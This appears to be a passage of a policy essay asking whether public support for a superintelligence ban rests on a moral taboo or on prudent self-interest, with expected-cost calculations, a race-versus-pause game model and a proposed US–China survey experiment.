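In the Iran experiments, respondents weighed foreign lives against American ones. Uncontrolled superintelligence would also endanger the country that built it, so the preference for compatriots that weakens the nuclear norm should strengthen a norm against building superintelligence. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that a government that understood the threat would have no incentive to build superintelligence, because it would be destroying itself. The weapons experiments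 offer some evidence for this, since Koch and Wells found that telling respondents about a risk of nuclear retaliation lowered support for a strike.

This protection works only if people believe in the danger. *If Anyone Builds It* concedes that some country might be reckless enough to build superintelligence if it believed this carried a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. People who reject superintelligence because it might kill them are also being prudent rather than observing a taboo. Their opposition may be strong, but it should weaken if someone persuades them that the risk is small.

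Another difference is that the nuclear taboo forbids using a weapon, while the proposed one would forbid building a technology. Americans find building easier to accept than use. In ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 21 percent supported developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons, another 49 percent supported researching them without deploying them, and 13 percent opposed any research. Allowing research but not deployment offers little safety with superintelligence, because a system that nobody can control might do harm before anyone decides to deploy it.

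People accept some bans on making things. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) lists human cloning beside biological and chemical weapons as an existing red line. But neither cloning nor chemical weapons offer a country anything like the power that superintelligence might, so countries have not been as tempted to break these bans.

A nuclear explosion is also a single, unmistakable act, whereas AI develops through many small improvements. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues that definitions of prohibited development should be as crisp as possible, but specialists have not agreed on any. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on research but leaves open which research to prohibit. It is hard for voters to feel revulsion at an act they can't recognise. Allison and colleagues trace people's aversion to certain weapons to "powerful heuristics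 about weapon type", and superintelligence does not yet belong to a type people know.

Governments could draw an artificial line, such as a limit on the computing power used to train a system. The boundary between nuclear and conventional weapons is partly artificial too, since it forbids even the smallest nuclear weapon but permits conventional raids that destroy a city. For now, the most powerful AI requires huge and expensive computations, which should make a violation easier to notice. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* warns that other methods may need far less computing power, and that its restrictions would not be robust to such methods.

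Finally, the weapons taboos developed over decades, while the campaign for a superintelligence taboo is new. About 68,000 people had signed the statement calling for a prohibition by late 2025, according to *From Slaves to Synths?*. A norm can begin before the harm it is meant to prevent, as the norm against gas did with the Hague Declaration of 1899. *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* suggests that AI research could become morally taboo within 20 years, after vivid failures of less powerful systems. But the Hague Declaration did not prevent gas warfare in 1915, and supporters of a superintelligence ban need theirs to hold from the start. Time does not guarantee a strong taboo either, since many Americans still approved of nuclear strikes after seven decades of non-use.

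### What a calculating public would choose

Support for a ban could survive a race without any taboo. Suppose that people simply compare expected costs, and give a catastrophe a cost of 100 and a rival's safe victory a cost of 20. The risk of catastrophe is 30 percent whoever builds superintelligence, and building it first stops the rival. If *q* is the chance that the rival builds it when one's own country holds back, then

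cost of building = 0.3 × 100 = 30

cost of restraint = *q* × (0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20) = 44*q*.

Restraint has the lower expected loss when *q*, the probability that the rival goes ahead, is below 30/44, or about 68 percent. A public that made this calculation would support a ban even if it thought the rival slightly more likely than not to go ahead, but would abandon the ban if it thought the rival almost certain to.

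The numbers are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. Each row of the table changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Restraint is better if the rival's chance of building is below |
|---|---|
| The original example | 68% |
| Risk of catastrophe is 5% | 21% |
| Risk of catastrophe is 15% | 47% |
| Risk of catastrophe is 50% | 83% |
| Rival's safe victory costs 50 | 46% |
| One's own safe victory brings a benefit of 20 | 36% |
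| Risk is 20% at home and 40% if the rival builds | 38% |
| Building first does not stop the rival | Restraint is always better |

In the last row, both countries may end up with superintelligence. If each system carries a separate 30 percent risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 51 percent. When the rival is certain to build, the expected loss is therefore 51 from building and 44 from restraint. The argument for racing thus depends on the belief that the winner can stop the loser from building. Someone who trusts American engineers more than Chinese ones also has a much stronger reason to race, even if they think both would take a serious risk.

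Verification could sustain support by changing what people expect the rival to do. Li (2026), in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, found that Americans and Chinese each trust the other's government least on AI, so an unverified promise would probably do little to convince either public that the other side will comply. Inspections can help because a government that expects inspectors to catch it has less reason to cheat, and because early detection gives the other side time to respond.

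Suppose that inspectors have a probability *v* of detecting a violation early enough for the country to resume work and still build first. Restraint then costs

*q* × [30*v* + 44(1 − *v*)].

Someone who sees an 80 percent chance that the rival will cheat would build superintelligence if there were no inspections, because the expected loss from restraint would be 35, more than the loss from building. If inspectors had an even chance of detecting a violation in time, the expected loss from restraint would fall to 29.6, slightly less than the loss from building. If inspections also deterred the rival enough to halve the chance of cheating, it would fall to 14.8. Inspections would therefore lead this person to support the ban without changing their moral views.

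Such inspections would be difficult, particularly for research that needs little equipment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that effective verification could help bring about agreements, but calls for developers to start work on it early. Public opinion seems to favour strong agreements. *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, by Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, reports a conjoint experiment with 45,135 people in six countries, including the United States and China. Support was higher for AI agreements that included more countries and had some means of enforcement.

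People may not make their own restraint conditional on the rival's, as the calculation assumes they do. Tingley and Tomz asked people in 26 countries about climate change and found little support for cutting fossil fuel use only if other countries did the same. People were more willing to support economic sanctions against polluters, especially those violating a treaty. If opinion on AI is similar, many voters might respond to Chinese cheating by demanding sanctions rather than an American programme.

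### When governments would choose a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to governments. In its model, two states each choose whether to race or pause. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a win by a racing state carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. When the winner takes everything, a state gets 1 for a safe win and 0 for a safe loss, and both states get −C in a catastrophe. The table uses the model's formulas to show each state's best choice when the two are equally capable and technological uncertainty is low.

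| Cost of catastrophe, C | If the rival pauses | If the rival races | Name of the situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Race | Race | Preemption |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 | Pause | Race | Trust |
| Above about 8.9 | Pause | Pause | Safe Harmony |

A fourth situation, Subversion, arises when one state is well ahead. The leader pauses because it expects to win anyway, while the other races to overtake it. The state that is behind must generally fear catastrophe more than the leader does before it will pause. This could be a problem for supporters of an American moratorium if voters believe China is ahead.

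On the model's scale, the catastrophe in the earlier example has a cost of C = 4. That puts it in the Trust situation, where each state wants to pause if the other will. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, similarly describes the race as a trust dilemma. In a trust dilemma, both sides prefer mutual restraint and race only because they doubt each other, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side gains by racing whatever the other does. Verification can therefore solve much of the problem in a trust dilemma.

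Under the formulas of Roussel and colleagues, pausing can be the better choice even when the rival is likely to race. With C = 4 and a 30 percent risk, pausing is better as long as the rival's chance of racing is below about 80 percent, compared with 68 percent in the simpler calculation. With a 15 percent risk, these limits fall to 69 and 47 percent. The model favours restraint more mainly because a state that races an equal rival wins only half the time, whereas the simpler calculation assumes that building always stops the rival.

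In this model, however, a state that "pauses" keeps developing the technology at maximum safety and can still win, so a pause is not quite a prohibition. If both states pause, one of them ends up with safe superintelligence. The model therefore has little bearing on a world in which nobody learns how to make the technology safe. It also treats each state as a single rational actor, although Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that elections can favour short-term decisions. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the prohibition, but anyone can check the formulas.

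Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm of losing control of AI has risen since 2023, citing open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. This evidence shows that more people are worried, but not how much harm they expect, which the model needs to predict whether a state will pause. It does establish that a government could support a moratorium entirely out of self-interest.

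### The missing experiment

A survey experiment could test whether the public's support for a ban is equally self-interested. Suppose that 4,000 Americans read one of eight versions of a news story about superintelligence. Every version would state that scientists have no reliable way to control it, and three details would vary at random:

- China could build it within a year, or not for at least ten years.
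- Experts put the risk of losing control at 5 percent, or at 30 percent.
- There is no agreement with China, or there is one under which inspectors can detect a violation months in advance.

The story should describe what China could do rather than what it is doing. Otherwise, some respondents would read that China is about to finish building superintelligence and also that inspectors have confirmed it is obeying a ban.

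Researchers would ask respondents whether the United States should build superintelligence and whether they would approve if the government did so. They would also ask about support for a worldwide ban, because research on autonomous weapons suggests that a rival's progress affects support for building the weapons more than it affects support for global limits.

| Change in the story | Expected result under a taboo | Expected result under prudence |
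|---|---|---|
| China is one year away instead of ten | Opposition to building hardly changes | Opposition falls |
| Inspectors verify an agreement | Opposition hardly changes | Opposition rises, especially when China is close |
| The risk is 5 percent instead of 30 | Opposition hardly changes | Opposition falls |

Opposition would also have to be high. If 40 percent opposed building in every version, at most a minority could hold a taboo. The most revealing version combines a low risk, a rival one year away from superintelligence and no agreement, because it gives someone who weighs the consequences the most reason to build. If 80 or 90 percent still opposed building, that would be strong evidence of a taboo.

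The risk estimate is the least reliable part of the test. The proposed taboo covers only superintelligence that nobody can control, and some respondents might take a 5 percent risk to mean that control is nearly assured. They could then approve of building superintelligence without giving up the taboo. Others might ignore the stated figure because they think catastrophe is certain, and their steady opposition would look like a taboo even if it came from fear for their own lives. Researchers should also ask respondents how likely they think a catastrophe is.

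With 4,000 people, the margin of error would be about 3 points for the average effect of each detail and about 6 points for the difference inspections make to the effect of China's progress. If China's progress reduced support for restraint by 15 points without inspections and by 3 points with them, the experiment could detect the difference. That result would indicate prudence and suggest that campaigners could gain more from making inspections credible than from moral persuasion.

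The survey should then give people who refused to build superintelligence a harder choice, such as one where a rival is a month away from building it. People who refuse once may accept when the options change, as some did in the 2024 Iran experiment. The survey should also ask whether it would be wrong for Britain or China to build superintelligence, since a taboo would apply to every country.

A survey's wording must not settle the question in advance. In *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016), Charli Carpenter criticised an experiment in which Michael Horowitz asked some respondents to assume that autonomous weapons would protect American troops and work better than the alternatives. A scenario in which building superintelligence first is certain to stop China would make a similar assumption. Half of the respondents could instead read that experts disagree about whether it would.

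People's reasons for objecting to a weapon also matter. *Algorithmic Aversion?* examined how concerns about accidents, responsibility for harm and the indignity of automated killing affect attitudes to "killer robots". Objections about accidents are prudential, but an objection about dignity could hold even if the weapon worked perfectly. A superintelligence experiment could likewise give some respondents an argument about losing control and others an argument that nobody has the right to impose that risk on the rest of humanity.

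Researchers should also run the experiment in China, because a ban that only Americans supported would not end the race. Chinese respondents may react to the risk much as Americans do. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* found that information about the risk of hitting the wrong target had similar effects in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. But in the conjoint experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg, Chinese respondents' preference for safety over innovation was not statistically significant. Some Chinese respondents may also hesitate to criticise a government programme, so a list experiment would be a useful check on their answers.
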